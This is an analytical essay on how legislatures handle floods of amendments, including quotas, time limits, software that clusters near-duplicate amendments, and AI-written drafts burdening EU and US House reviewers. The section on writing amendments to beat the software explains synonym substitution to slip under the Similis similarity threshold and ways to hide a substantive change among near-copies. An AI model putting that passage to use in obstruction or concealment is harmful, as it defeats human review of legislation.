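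A summary vote is faster than the kangaroo because nobody has to compare the amendments or even read them. But a deputy who would prefer an amended version and could accept the original passage has to decide how to vote before knowing whether the amendment could pass.

Rule 85-bis guarantees each party group some votes anyway. When the president uses summary votes or votes on a common principle, a group may flag a number of its members' amendments, and the chamber must vote on those. The number is one tenth of the group's membership per article, on average:

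flagged amendments = (members ÷ 10) × articles

A group of 60 can therefore flag 120 amendments to a bill with 20 articles. Because the limit is an average, the group can flag 30 amendments to one article and none to some others. With 400 deputies in the chamber, all the groups together can flag an average of about 40 amendments per article, however many they file. The limit doubles for bills that convert a decree-law into statute.

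One weakness of the formula is that whoever drafts the bill decides how many articles it has. If the government combined the 20 articles into one, the group of 60 could flag six amendments instead of 120. The president may raise that limit, and Fuccaro reports that presidents have occasionally done so for bills with very long articles. The president may also admit important amendments from deputies who disagree with their own group.

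### How the safeguard became a ceiling

The rule was supposed to set a minimum, but according to Piccirilli, the Chamber came to vote only on flagged amendments, even when the president had given no sign of using summary votes or votes on principle. He cites earlier work by the parliamentary scholar Nicola Lupo and a 2021 article by M. Nardini on flagging in emergency health legislation. Fuccaro adds that the Chamber does this even when the opposition is not obstructing much.

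The flagging rule seems to have encouraged presidents to use methods that reduce the number of votes more freely. Groups can flag amendments only when the president uses one of these methods, so routine flagging made the methods look routine too. Before 1997, presidents had used summary votes cautiously because the effects were so severe. Once each group had a guaranteed share, presidents had less reason to hold back. Fuccaro calls flagging a "Trojan horse" for this reason.

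Other safeguards in the rule have also done little. The rule bars these methods for constitutional bills and for bills of exceptional importance that concern basic constitutional rights, but the Chamber has read the second category so narrowly that it used the methods on the 2005 electoral law. Presidents have hardly used their power to admit amendments from dissenting deputies, so a deputy whose group won't flag an amendment has almost no way to get a vote on it. Amendments from the government and the committee don't count against any quota.

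One defence of the practice is that deputies can still file as many amendments as they like and have them discussed. Discussion has some value, since a good argument may persuade the government to adopt an idea. But an amendment that never gets a vote cannot change the bill by itself. In an earlier book that Fuccaro quotes, Piccirilli wrote that filing an amendment had become a "proposal of a proposal", and suggested that the strictest forms of the practice might violate deputies' constitutional freedom to act independently of their parties. Other scholars disagree and would require groups to select their most important amendments to counter obstruction.

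Requiring groups to choose makes sense when there is a flood. The Italian mistake was to keep the limit when there wasn't one.

### Blocks of speaking time in France

In 2006, opponents of a bill to privatise the French state gas company, Gaz de France, filed about 137,000 amendments. A constitutional reform in 2008 and new rules in 2009 allowed the National Assembly to fix the total debating time for a bill and divide it among the party groups. Every group gets a minimum, and most of the rest goes to the opposition. When a group has used up its time, the Assembly votes on its remaining amendments without debate.

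The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws and parliamentary rules, accepted this system of time limits in 2009 on the condition that the total time is never so short that it deprives the debate of clarity and sincerity. This condition is vague, but it prevents a majority from setting a one-hour limit.

An important advantage of separate blocks of time over a single deadline is that a group spending hours on near-copies uses up only its own time, not time that the whole chamber needs.

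The pension reforms of 2020 and 2023 show what can happen when the Assembly does not use separate blocks. In 2023 the government put its reform into a social-security financing bill, which had a constitutional deadline for the first reading. Time ran out before deputies reached the article that raised the retirement age from 62 to 64, the main point of the reform. In both years the government eventually used Article 49.3 of the constitution, under which a bill passes the Assembly without a vote unless deputies bring down the government.

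Giving each group a separate block of time would not have guaranteed a debate on the retirement age, because deputies take a bill in order and a group could still have spent all its time on the early articles. But that would have been the group's own choice, and other groups could have saved time for the retirement-age article.

### Sixteen thousand amendments to a bank bill

In spring 2020, Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, was considering a bill to stop nationalised banks from returning to their former owners. The International Monetary Fund had made the bill a condition of a loan. Ukrainians called the bill "anti-Kolomoisky" after Ihor Kolomoisky, an owner of PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, until the state took it over in 2016. Before the second reading, members filed more than 16,000 amendments.

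Seven members filed nearly all of the amendments, according to Hromadske's *Most of the 16,335 Amendments to “Anti-Kolomoisky” Bill Filed by 7 MPs*. Anton Polyakov filed 6,033 and the other six filed between 1,199 and 1,911 each, for a combined 15,732, or 96 percent of the total in the headline. Five of the seven belonged to the governing party, Servant of the People, and Polyakov had been expelled from it. One of the five, Olga Vasylevska-Smaglyuk, had worked for Kolomoisky's television channel. She said her amendments would bring the bill into line with a rival draft of her own. Kolomoisky said he hadn't asked anyone for favours. It isn't clear whether any of the seven used software.

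Under the Rada's rules, members had to vote on every amendment the committee had rejected if its author insisted, and the author could speak in support of it. Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Legislative Puzzle* estimated that 16,000 votes at 15 seconds each would take more than 66 hours, even if members did nothing but press buttons. With speeches, it would have taken far longer. The Rada had just needed 52 days to vote on 4,018 amendments to a bill on farmland, the Kyiv Post reported. At the same pace, the 16,579 amendments that the committee counted on the bank bill would have taken

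16,579 ÷ (4,018 ÷ 52) ≈ 215 days

Three members proposed limiting speaking time on bills with more than 2,000 amendments. The Rada could have chosen to skip debate on the rejected amendments and give each party faction ten minutes and each independent three. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives pointed out that this would not have shortened the 66 hours of voting. Ontario's time limit in 1997 did not cover voting either. The three members withdrew their proposal in May.

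### Five amendments per faction

On 16 April the Rada adopted a quota instead, with 242 votes in favour. OPORA, a Ukrainian civic group that monitors elections and parliament, set out how it would work:

1. A bill qualifies if it has at least 500 amendments and at least five times as many amendments as articles.
2. At least 226 members, a majority of the Rada's 450 seats, must vote to use the special procedure for that bill.
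3. The committee draws up a table of all the amendments it supports.
4. Each faction or group may add five amendments that the committee rejected, and each independent member may add one.

The other rejected amendments don't reach the full chamber. Amendments the committee accepts don't count towards the five, so a party has an incentive to write some that the committee might accept.

Ukrinform's *Ukraine's parliament to consider banking bill under special procedure* reported that 255 members voted on 30 April to use the procedure for the bank bill. When the bill reached the chamber on 13 May, the table contained 241 amendments. The committee's chair, Danylo Hetmantsev, told members that it had accepted 230 of them in full, in part or in different words, and rejected 11. Several authors used their speaking time to attack the whole bill. According to the Verkhovna Rada record, members voted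 on four of the 11 and rejected all four. Interfax-Ukraine's *Rada adopts banking law necessary for IMF program, with 270 affirmative votes* (2020) reported that the bill passed that day with 270 votes.

The quota clearly worked for the full chamber, but it did not help the committee, which still had to deal with all 16,579 amendments. Hetmantsev said it had done so in a week. Even working day and night, it would have had about 36 seconds for each one, so it must have handled most of them in bulk or hardly looked at them. That may have been good enough for near-copies. Still, the committee accepted at least one of Polyakov's amendments, so rejecting his whole batch unread would have lost something it considered useful.

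Polyakov also found a gap in the quota, which covered only rejected amendments. He asked the chamber to confirm three amendments that the committee had accepted. The first was his own, and he used his speech on it to accuse the government of destroying the banking system. Then 291 members voted to keep the amendment. If an opponent could demand such a vote on all 230 accepted amendments, at two minutes each, the votes would take almost eight hours, which is a long delay for one bill but much shorter than 215 days.

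MPs could still file amendments freely, so the new procedure did not end the floods. A later bill to ban religious organisations linked to Moscow drew 1,200 amendments, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian MPs submit 1,200 amendments to bill banning Moscow-linked religious organizations*. The committee's deputy head, Yevheniia Kravchuk, thought two-thirds of them looked like spam. She was also a deputy leader of the governing party's faction, and the opposition might have judged the amendments differently.

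### One bill under each limit

To illustrate the differences, suppose a chamber of 400 members is debating a bill with 20 articles. Party A, which governs, has 200 members and has filed 50 amendments. Party B has 120 members and 450 amendments, and Party C has 60 members and 500 amendments. Party D has only 20 members but has used software to file 49,000, bringing the total to 50,000. Each vote takes one minute, and the committee has accepted none of the amendments. The table shows how many of each party's amendments would get a vote.

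| Limit | A | B | C | D | Voting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 450 | 500 | 49,000 | 833 hours |
| Ten hours of speaking time per party | 50 | 450 | 500 | 49,000 | 833 hours |
| Ten amendments per member | 50 | 450 | 500 | 200 | 20 hours |
| Italian flagging | 50 | 240 | 120 | 40 | 7.5 hours |
| Ukrainian quota | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 minutes |

The time limit shortens the debate but not the voting. Even if each show of hands takes only five seconds, 50,000 votes take 69 hours. At two minutes per speech, each party could present 300 amendments, so B and C would have to leave some of theirs undebated, and D would have to leave 48,700.

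A cap of ten amendments per member works best in this example, because it stops party D without removing any of the other parties' amendments. But I chose the numbers to make the difference visible, and if every member used the cap in full, there would be 4,000 amendments, which would take almost 67 hours to vote on.

Italian flagging and the Ukrainian quota save more time, but they leave B and C worse off. Under Italian flagging, C loses 380 of its 500 amendments because D ran a program. D loses 48,960, but this is a very small loss if they were near-copies.

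### Who loses under a quota

An equal quota is hardest on the party with the most separate points to make. If C's 500 amendments correct 500 separate mistakes, five votes are far too few. The Italian formula gives larger groups more votes, but a large group does not necessarily have better ideas, and a small one may include the chamber's only experts on the subject. Defenders of quotas can reply that no chamber has time for everything, and that a party is better placed than the presiding officer to rank its own proposals. A party can also combine several corrections in one amendment, although members who like only some of them then face the same problem as with the nine-point Esposito amendment. A better answer is to let the presiding officer increase the quota when a party can show that its amendments raise different issues.

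Dissenting members have a different problem when the quota belongs to the party, because its leaders decide what the chamber votes on. In Ukraine, the five Servant of the People members who had filed nearly half of the amendments to a bill their own government wanted had to share five places with the rest of their faction. An independent had one place to himself. The Opposition Platform – For Life faction had five places for 44 members, almost nine members per place, so leaving a faction could improve a member's chances of getting an amendment voted on.

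Fifty-three members made a similar complaint to the Constitutional Court of Ukraine, which considered their petition in September 2020. They argued that factions had taken control of their members' amendments while independents had gained more rights (Constitutional Court of Ukraine, *The Court examined the case files on the constitutionality of the Law*, 2020). Italy's rule on dissenting deputies would be a reasonable remedy if presidents used it. A chamber could also reserve a few places for amendments signed by any ten members, whatever their party.

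Majorities can also abuse the trigger. In Ukraine, amendments count toward the threshold regardless of who filed them. A governing party with 226 votes could file 500 trivial amendments to its own bill, vote to use the special procedure and leave each opposition faction with only five amendments. There is no evidence that this happened with the bank bill, where the flood threatened a loan the government needed. A chamber could prevent this abuse by counting only amendments from outside the majority, or by limiting only the parties that file more than a certain number.

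The Agency for Legislative Initiatives suggested that opposition parties had turned to obstruction partly because a single party held a majority and did not talk to them. It argued that limiting their rights might solve a particular crisis but, in the longer term, would risk giving one party a monopoly on power. Opposition members asked for the new procedure to be temporary, and the speaker, Dmytro Razumkov, agreed in principle. An expiry date would be a sensible protection against what happened in Italy, because the chamber would have to justify the quota again even if it had become used to it.

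### Many names

A quota per submitter limits the total only if the number of submitters is limited:

maximum number of items = quota × number of names

A limit of 100 amendments per member would still allow the Rada's 450 seats a total of 45,000, almost three times the flood of 2020. Anyone trying to get round such a limit would need enough colleagues willing to sign. While members were still filing amendments to the bank bill, UNIAN quoted the opposition member Yaroslav Zhelezniak as saying that one colleague had filed more than 6,000 and that three more packages of 1,500 each had arrived. The similar sizes could mean, but don't prove, that somebody had divided one batch among several members.

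A party can also increase its quota by splitting up. Under the Ukrainian quota, the faction of 44 could have put 44 rejected amendments on the list instead of five if all its members had become independents. A quota proportional to size gives parties less to gain from splitting than an equal one does. Under the Italian formula, a group of 60 can flag six amendments per article, and three groups of 20 can flag two each, for the same total.

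Both kinds of quota depend on an accurate count of members. Parliaments have one because each seat requires an election. Where anyone can open an account for free, one person can open 1,000 and collect 1,000 quotas, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A proportional quota doesn't prevent this, since the false accounts also make the group look larger. The quota has to depend on something hard to duplicate, such as a verified identity or a refundable deposit. Requiring a verified identity excludes people with good reason to stay anonymous, and a deposit is a greater burden for those with little money.

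## Software that sorts or reads the text

Unlike quotas, selection and grouping depend on knowing which amendments are alike, and parliaments now use software to help identify them. In September 2015, Italian Senate staff used an experimental program called GEM (*Gestore Emendamenti*, or amendment manager) to put all 82,730,460 of Roberto Calderoli's amendments in order in three days, or about 320 per second, according to Senato della Repubblica's *L’intelligenza artificiale in Senato* (2025). Pietro Grasso still refused nearly all of the amendments without reading them.

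### How software finds near-copies

GEM now includes Similis, a program that the Senate developed with Italy's National Research Council to group amendments with similar wording. Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate*, describe how it works, roughly as follows:

1. It deletes very common words, such as "the" and "of", and cuts the rest down to their stems, so that "senator" and "senators" count as the same word.
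2. It counts how often each remaining word occurs, which turns an amendment into a list of numbers.
3. It compares the lists in pairs and gives each pair a score from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).
4. It puts amendments into one cluster only if every pair in the cluster scores at least 0.8. Without this condition, a chain of small changes could link two amendments that have little in common.

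The score is called cosine similarity. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times that word i occurs in each text, then

score = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

When neither text repeats a word, this is the number of shared words divided by √(words in one text × words in the other).

Here are three invented amendments:

- P: Senators may hold another public office during their term.
- Q: Senators may not hold another public office during their term.
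- R: Members of the chamber may accept a second public post during their term.

P has nine words, Q has ten and R has 13. If the software keeps every word as it stands, the scores are:

| Pair | Meaning | Shared words | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and Q | Opposite | 9 | 0.95 |
| P and R | Nearly the same | 5 | 0.46 |
| Q and R | Opposite | 5 | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the software wrongly puts P and Q in one cluster and leaves R out. If the chamber then held a single vote on the cluster, senators who oppose P because they want Q would have no good way to vote.

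A higher threshold would not solve this. An amendment of *n* different words scores √(*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)) against the same amendment with "not" added, which is 0.995 for 100 words and still 0.82 for two.

Deleting common words can make the problem worse. Snowball's *An Italian stop word list*, a standard list of words to delete, includes *non* (not), *contro* (against) and *più* (more). Similis's list, from the programming library NLTK, probably contains the same words. If so, P and Q would score exactly 1 in Italian. The method also ignores word order, so it treats "the council may dismiss the president" and "the president may dismiss the council" as identical.

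### Tests on real amendments

To test Similis, Agnoloni and colleagues compared its clusters with those that committee staff made by hand for two sets of amendments. They measured agreement using adjusted mutual information (AMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI), both of which are 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. On 659 amendments to one bill, Similis scored about 0.95 on both measures. On 1,247 amendments to another, it scored 0.71 on AMI and 0.35 on ARI.

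Many of the errors came from very short amendments that share nearly all their words but delete different provisions, such as "in paragraph 1, letter s), delete number 1)" and the same text with "number 2)". Agnoloni and colleagues therefore used another program to turn each legal reference into a single code, such as DIVCOM1LETAITEM2. References to different provisions then no longer had words in common, and agreement rose to 0.87 and 0.83.

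Amendments that read only "delete the article" were harder to sort. Similis grouped them all together because their text does not identify the article. Adding a code for the article separated them, but the overall scores barely changed, and fell slightly on the larger set. An average score can therefore hide a serious kind of error that affects only a few items.

A language model can compare meaning as well as wording. Sajeva, Iannucci and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering Amendments with Semantic Embeddings*, tried this with CLAMSE, which uses small language models to turn each amendment into numbers that partly reflect its meaning. They tested it on nearly the same set of amendments:

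| Method | AMI | ARI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similis, words only | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| CLAMSE | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Similis with coded legal references | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Sajeva and colleagues compared CLAMSE only with the words-only version of Similis, and CLAMSE did better. Coding the legal references helped much more than the language models did. But the language models were general-purpose and had no training on amendments, so the result is little evidence of what a current large model could do.

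Neither test involved a flood. The largest cluster that staff found in the Similis tests had 13 amendments, and most had two or three. Calderoli's near-copies would have been easier to recognise as similar, but there were far too many pairs to compare:

82,730,460² ÷ 2 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵

Comparing every pair of amendments would take about 108 years at a million comparisons per second. Agnoloni and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits thousands of amendments, not millions. A random sample of 1,000 would have needed fewer than 500,000 comparisons, which Similis could have handled if it had existed in 2015.

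### Summaries and predicted texts

French ministries have to prepare the government's position on every amendment. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes how the country's tax administration used software to help with this for the 2024 finance bill, which drew about 5,400 amendments. A fairly simple program that looked for key terms assigned 94 percent of them to an office in under ten minutes. That figure includes any that were assigned wrongly, but an office that receives the wrong amendment can pass it on. A second program compared the texts and matched about one-sixth of the amendments to existing ones, so that officials could reuse earlier work.

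LLaMandement is a large language model that the French government adapted from Meta's LLaMA to write neutral summaries of amendments for the briefing notes ministers use during debates. It meets a real need because parliament receives tens of thousands of amendments a year, averaging about two pages each.

Errors in a summary are harder to notice than errors in assignment. Gesnouin and colleagues reproduce an amendment that would raise the tax-free allowance for people who cycle or share a car to work from €800 to €1,000 a year. It would cover the lost revenue with an additional tobacco tax. Its sponsors' explanation concentrates on the allowance. A summary that did the same would be accurate, but a minister who read only the summary would not know about the tobacco tax.

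The Italian Senate is also testing generative AI to make amendments easier to understand. One tool applies an amendment to a bill and shows the resulting law beside the original, with deletions in red and additions in green. This could solve the problem with P and Q, because a reader would see the added "not" at once. It could also help with R if a person or a program compared the resulting laws instead of the amendments. Another tool explains "mute" amendments, which contain so many references to other laws that hardly anyone can understand them.

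### What a chamber can delegate

The Senate requires that people stay in command. In a longer study with the same title as the Senate's paper, Araco, Battistoni and colleagues (2025) write that nobody may use or circulate AI output until a person has validated it and taken full responsibility for it. They also name "algorithmic obstruction" as a possible abuse of AI. An Italian law of September 2025 requires human oversight of AI systems more generally.

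Even the order of amendments needs checking, because it can decide which of them get a vote. Suppose a bill sets senators' terms at five years, and two amendments would change that to six and seven. The seven-year amendment should come first because it is further from the bill. If the software puts the six-year amendment first and the Senate approves it, the seven-year amendment lapses without a vote.

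Verrigno (2026), in *Quando il Parlamento incontra la “tecnica”*, argues that unchecked errors of this kind could restrict a member's constitutional right to propose amendments. The Italian constitution doesn't mention that right explicitly, but in 2019 the Constitutional Court recognised it as part of each member's power to initiate legislation. Verrigno approves of the present tools because officials check the order the tools propose and can change it. Members of the Chamber of Deputies can also follow their amendments in an app and use it to appeal when the chair rules one inadmissible.

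How much a chamber can safely delegate depends largely on whether anyone would notice a mistake:

| Task | What happens if the software is wrong | Can the chamber delegate it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending an amendment to an office | The office passes it on | Yes |
| Marking amendments as similar | A reader can see the difference, if the screen shows it | Yes |
| Proposing an order of votes | An amendment may lose its vote | Only if officials check the order |
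| Summarising an amendment | The reader may miss a provision | Only alongside the full text |
| Dropping an amendment as a duplicate or as spam | Probably nobody finds out | No |

Sorting leaves the decision with members, because every amendment is still there for them to read. But it can easily lead to judging that some amendments need no attention, which is itself a decision about them. *Automated Clustering of Similar Amendments* (Notarstefano, 2016) proposed grouping the Senate's computer-generated amendments so that the chamber could "get rid of them in one sweep". If staff do not look inside the groups first, the program's grouping effectively determines which amendments are discarded.

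Verrigno also considers a detector that would pick out machine-written amendments so that the chair could rule them inadmissible. He recognises that this would stop minorities from using obstruction as a safeguard.

### Writing amendments to beat the software

The Senate has published the code for Similis and its threshold of 0.8. Members can therefore check how it works, but anyone planning a flood can also learn how to avoid it. If an amendment has *n* different words and someone replaces *k* of them with synonyms, the new version scores (*n* − *k*) ÷ *n* against the old one. Replacing 21 words in 100 brings the score to 0.79, just below the threshold.

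People may still recognise amendments written by software. Verrigno describes a flood in the Sicilian regional assembly in December 2023, when an opposition group used AI software to write amendments to the budget. Many differed only by a synonym or a phrase. Experienced officials identified the sets of similar amendments, and the chair of the budget committee ruled them inadmissible because they changed nothing of substance. The officials could do this in one committee, but a larger flood could have taken up all their time. Verrigno expects the human check on the software's work to become the main source of delay.

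A submitter could also exploit the threshold in the other direction, by making different amendments look alike. Two amendments that share 400 words of standard text and have 50 different words each would score about 0.89, even if those 50 words made entirely separate proposals. Someone could hide a harmful change this way among harmless near-copies. Opponents could file 50 near-copies of a rival's serious amendment to make it look like part of a flood.

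CLAMSE would create another place to hide a change, because its models read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of an amendment. A change after that point would not affect the score. About 3 percent of the amendments in its test were longer than 512 tokens.

Keeping the threshold secret would probably not protect a chamber for long, since a submitter could roughly infer it from which amendments are grouped together. A better safeguard would be to show staff the exact words that differ within each cluster and have them read some clusters in full. If the chamber votes on a cluster as a whole, any member should be able to remove an amendment from it beforehand.

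### The bill that computers read aloud

All these safeguards assume that people have time to check the software. Araco and colleagues write that the Senate has never handled a document without careful human supervision. But to check 82,730,460 amendments in three eight-hour days in 2015, the 150 people it had assigned to Calderoli's earlier batch would each have had to check more than six a second. They may well have supervised the process carefully, but they cannot have checked each amendment.

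A US court has considered a case in which a legislative chamber completed a required step in a way that nobody could follow. Colorado's constitution requires each house to read every bill aloud in full on two different days, unless all members present agree to skip the reading. On 11 March 2019, Republican senators insisted on a full reading of a 2,023-page bill that reorganised the state's laws on professions and occupations. The Colorado Sun (2021) called the bill noncontroversial, and John Cooke, the senator who asked for the reading, was one of its main sponsors. The request was meant to use up the Democratic majority's time.

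Two staff members read the bill for about three and a half hours. The secretary of the Senate, Cindi Markwell, then had staff load it onto four to six computers, which read different parts at the same time, at about 650 words a minute each. Republicans asked her and the Senate's president to slow the computers down, and both refused. The computers finished in about four hours. By these figures, they read between 624,000 and 936,000 words, which would take one person 69 to 104 hours at 150 words a minute.

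Cooke and two colleagues sued the next morning. A district court ordered the Senate to read the bill intelligibly, and the bill became law in April. In *Markwell v. Cooke* (2021), four of the Colorado Supreme Court's seven justices held that the computers had not "read" the bill. The majority listened to a recording and could not make out the words. It found that the noise fit none of the dictionary definitions of reading that the parties had offered, and could not serve the rule's purpose of protecting the state from hasty legislation. But it struck out the district court's instruction to read at "an understandable speed", because it considered the method of reading a matter for the legislature.

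Justice Monica Márquez, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, argued that "read" simply means to utter words aloud, and the computers had uttered every word. Reading bills aloud dates from a time when there were no printed copies and many legislators could not read. By 1876, when Colorado adopted its constitution, printing had made the practice largely ceremonial. Both parties had sped up readings in similar ways before. In 2003, under a Republican majority, 15 people read different pages of a 28-page bill at once, and in 2017 about a dozen staff members read a 600-page budget in half an hour. Márquez worried that the ruling cast doubt on laws passed in this way.

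Justice William Hood added that courts should defer to a legislature's interpretation of its own procedures. In 1978 the same court had let legislators count an earlier attendance roll call as a vote, treating "present" as "aye", partly because members could object.

The dissenters are probably right that no senator needed the reading to learn what was in the bill. But the better remedy for a pointless requirement is to change it, and the majority was right that senators could not satisfy it with noise. Márquez's criticism that the majority set no standard is also fair, because a legislature could not tell from the ruling whether a single computer reading at 300 words a minute would be acceptable.

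The court ruled only on the word "read", but its reasoning supports the broader principle that a review step people carry out in form only does not count as review. Speed alone is not the problem, since members in Toronto could still tell what they were voting on when the chair read out only street names. In Colorado, a senator who relied on the computers could not have noticed if they had skipped 100 pages.

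A chamber can test its own checks in a similar way, by adding a "not" to one amendment in a trial cluster and asking staff to validate the cluster as usual. If they approve it without noticing the change, their approval of real clusters is little evidence that the amendments in them belong together.

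## Other human review queues filled by machine-written text

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that by November 2026, European Parliament officials were worried about a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which cited nonexistent laws. There is no sign that anyone was trying to delay a bill. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have a lot to write, and chatbots let them write it quickly. The people who translate, check and answer the amendments have about as many hours as before, so they can face the same imbalance between volume and review time as the Italian Senate, even when nobody is deliberately obstructing them.

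### Two days for one piece of advice

The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a case in which an AI tool misadvised an MEP on a point of law and the Parliament's lawyers spent two days showing that the advice was mistaken. Refuting a legal claim can take longer than confirming one, because a lawyer often needs only the supporting provision to confirm a claim but may have to search every place where support could be to refute it. A hundred such pieces of advice would take 200 working days to refute, most of a working year.

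Invented laws are much easier to catch. EU laws have reference numbers in an official database, so a program could check the citations in an amendment when a member files it and send back any that don't match a law in the database. This check would not catch an amendment that misstates what a real law says.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI-written amendments, and the best evidence is indirect. heise online's *AI floods EU institutions with requests and hallucinations* (2026) describes a flood of amendments and questions. In July, several committee chairs complained that MEPs and their assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments. The Next Web's *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (2026) lists the signs as a surge in amendments needing translation, recognisable drafting styles and the occasional invented law. About 2,100 people, roughly 20 percent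 of the Parliament's staff, were using AI every day. Each amendment is expensive to translate because the EU has 24 official languages, and that expense comes before anyone has judged the amendment.

Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP, said he understood why colleagues used AI, given their workload, but saw writing amendments and speeches as work voters had elected him to do. Members who use AI because of their workload may well believe in the amendments they file, so a rule against obstruction would not address the problem.

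The Parliament is preparing guidelines that will ask people to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check their work before sending it out. The request to check work could save the lawyers the most time, because it gives that task to the person who asked the chatbot, but it will be hard to enforce. Staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but MEPs have no such duty, and the Parliament may need to change its rules of procedure to bind them.

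It is also building its own AI platform, the EPGenAI Hub, so that members stop pasting draft laws into public chatbots. The platform should help with confidentiality, but it will not reduce the number of amendments, and a convenient official chatbot could increase that number. No figures exist yet on the effect of either measure.

### The lawyers who draft bills for the US House

The US House of Representatives has better figures. Its Office of the Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into the text of bills and amendments. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, compared the opening weeks of the last two Congresses:

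| First 60 days | 2023 | 2025 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to the office for legislation | 3,271 | 5,623 | 72% |
| Bills introduced in the House | 1,259 | 1,744 | 39% |

The office had hired more attorneys, going from 59 in 2022 to 73 in April 2025, but requests grew faster, from about 55 per attorney to 77. Sixty days contain about 42 working days, so each attorney has a little over four hours per request, before any time for amendments or training new colleagues. Burke calls the training a bottleneck because the experts who could clear the backlog also have to teach the recruits. The attorneys' average experience had fallen from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1.

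AI does not explain all of this. Burke does not mention it as a cause, and the number of bills introduced per Congress rose from 6,536 in 2015–16 to 9,709 in 2021–22, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out.

More recently, AI seems to have increased the work per request. Staff in members' offices and outside groups now send the lawyers drafts written by ChatGPT or Claude. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation for which the reporter interviewed eight officials with experience of the office. An anonymous adviser to the office on AI told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributes this comparison to Politico's sources in general, but Stan traces it to the adviser alone. It is an impression,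 and nobody appears to have timed the work.

The errors make the claim believable, though. Some AI drafts define "state" as just the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme. Others cite earlier statutes incorrectly. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said AI would miss whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. For someone who pays tax at 22 percent, a $1,000 deduction saves $220, while a $1,000 credit saves $1,000.

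A lawyer who reads "deduction" in a chatbot's draft can't tell whether the member or the program chose the word. The lawyer has to ask, and the member's staff may not know. Engadget reports that staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn an issue as deeply.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) contrasts this with the method of Ward Hussey, who drafted most tax bills for much of the postwar period. Hussey questioned committee staff about the policy, its effects and the alternatives before writing the text. With an AI draft, the drafter asks the same questions after the text exists, while repairing it. The post notes that this order became common long before AI, after the House's tax committee began in the mid-1990s to require full legislative language before its sessions. It suggests that AI could help if staff used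 it to work through a policy in several rounds instead of producing a finished bill in one.

Some submitters evidently don't read what they send. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a member of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of a defence bill, including the time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna replied that most staff use AI and that there was nothing illegal about it. She was right about the law, but a reviewer has little reason to trust the rest of the text if the staff member did not read its first line.

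### Less review for those who want less

One of the office's defences is a "formatting only" track, which it set up shortly before Burke's testimony. Clients who already have a text can ask the office to put it into the proper form without legal review, so the lawyers can concentrate on clients who want their advice.

This makes sense because at least 65 percent of the drafts the office prepared in the 2023–24 Congress were never introduced. It prepared 30,494 bills, and members introduced only 10,564. Fully reviewing every draft would take scarce hours away from texts that will be debated. The danger is that a professionally formatted bill looks as if a lawyer has checked it. The office could reduce this risk by marking bills that have not had a full review and requiring one before a committee takes them up. Burke gives no figures for how many clients chose the new track or how much time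 it saved.

The House also has software called the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a proposal would change current law. If it cannot match a change to a place in the law, it returns an error, so drafters can find bad citations before a lawyer sees them. It would not have flagged the narrow definition of "state", which is well-formed text with the wrong effect.

### When an AI draft saves time

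Reviewers with a backlog are tempted to use AI themselves. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares research and bill summaries for Congress, tested AI on its backlog of summaries. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026), the service's director told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3 percent of the results met its standards. She said $1.6 million would help the service hire specialists and obtain a more accurate model.

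A short calculation shows why that test failed to help. Suppose that a person needs *w* minutes to write a summary and *c* minutes to check one, and that a share *p* of the AI drafts are good enough to use. If a bad draft is no help at all, the average time per summary with AI is

c + (1 − p)w

This is shorter than *w* only if *c* is less than *pw*. For a summary that takes two hours to write, with *p* at 3 percent, checking would have to take less than 3.6 minutes. If half of the drafts were good enough, checking would save time if it took less than an hour.

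The assumption is a little harsh, since a bad draft may contain some usable sentences. These systems are also improving quickly, so a model that fails today could pass in a year. But the condition will still apply, and it explains how a draft produced with no effort can slow the whole job.

The lawyers in the House are in a worse position, because they did not ask for the drafts. If repairing a draft takes longer than starting again, they would do better to put it aside and ask the member for a one-page description of what the law should do. A chatbot could write that page too, but the lawyers could read it much faster, and the member could more easily notice if it was wrong.

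### More complaints from more people

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54 percent more than in the previous year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). The office attributes part of the rise to chatbots that suggest it to people who ask for help with the EU administration. These people may have written their complaints themselves, so this part of the rise may not be machine-written text.

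Per-person limits like those parliaments use would do nothing here. If 1,200 more people each send one complaint, a limit of five per person removes none of them.

The office opened 492 inquiries in 2025, up 19 percent. Working backwards from the percentages, it had about 2,270 complaints and 413 inquiries in 2024:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | about 2,270 | 3,490 | about 1,220 |
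| Inquiries | about 413 | 492 | about 79 |
| Inquiries per 100 complaints | 18 | 14 | 6 |

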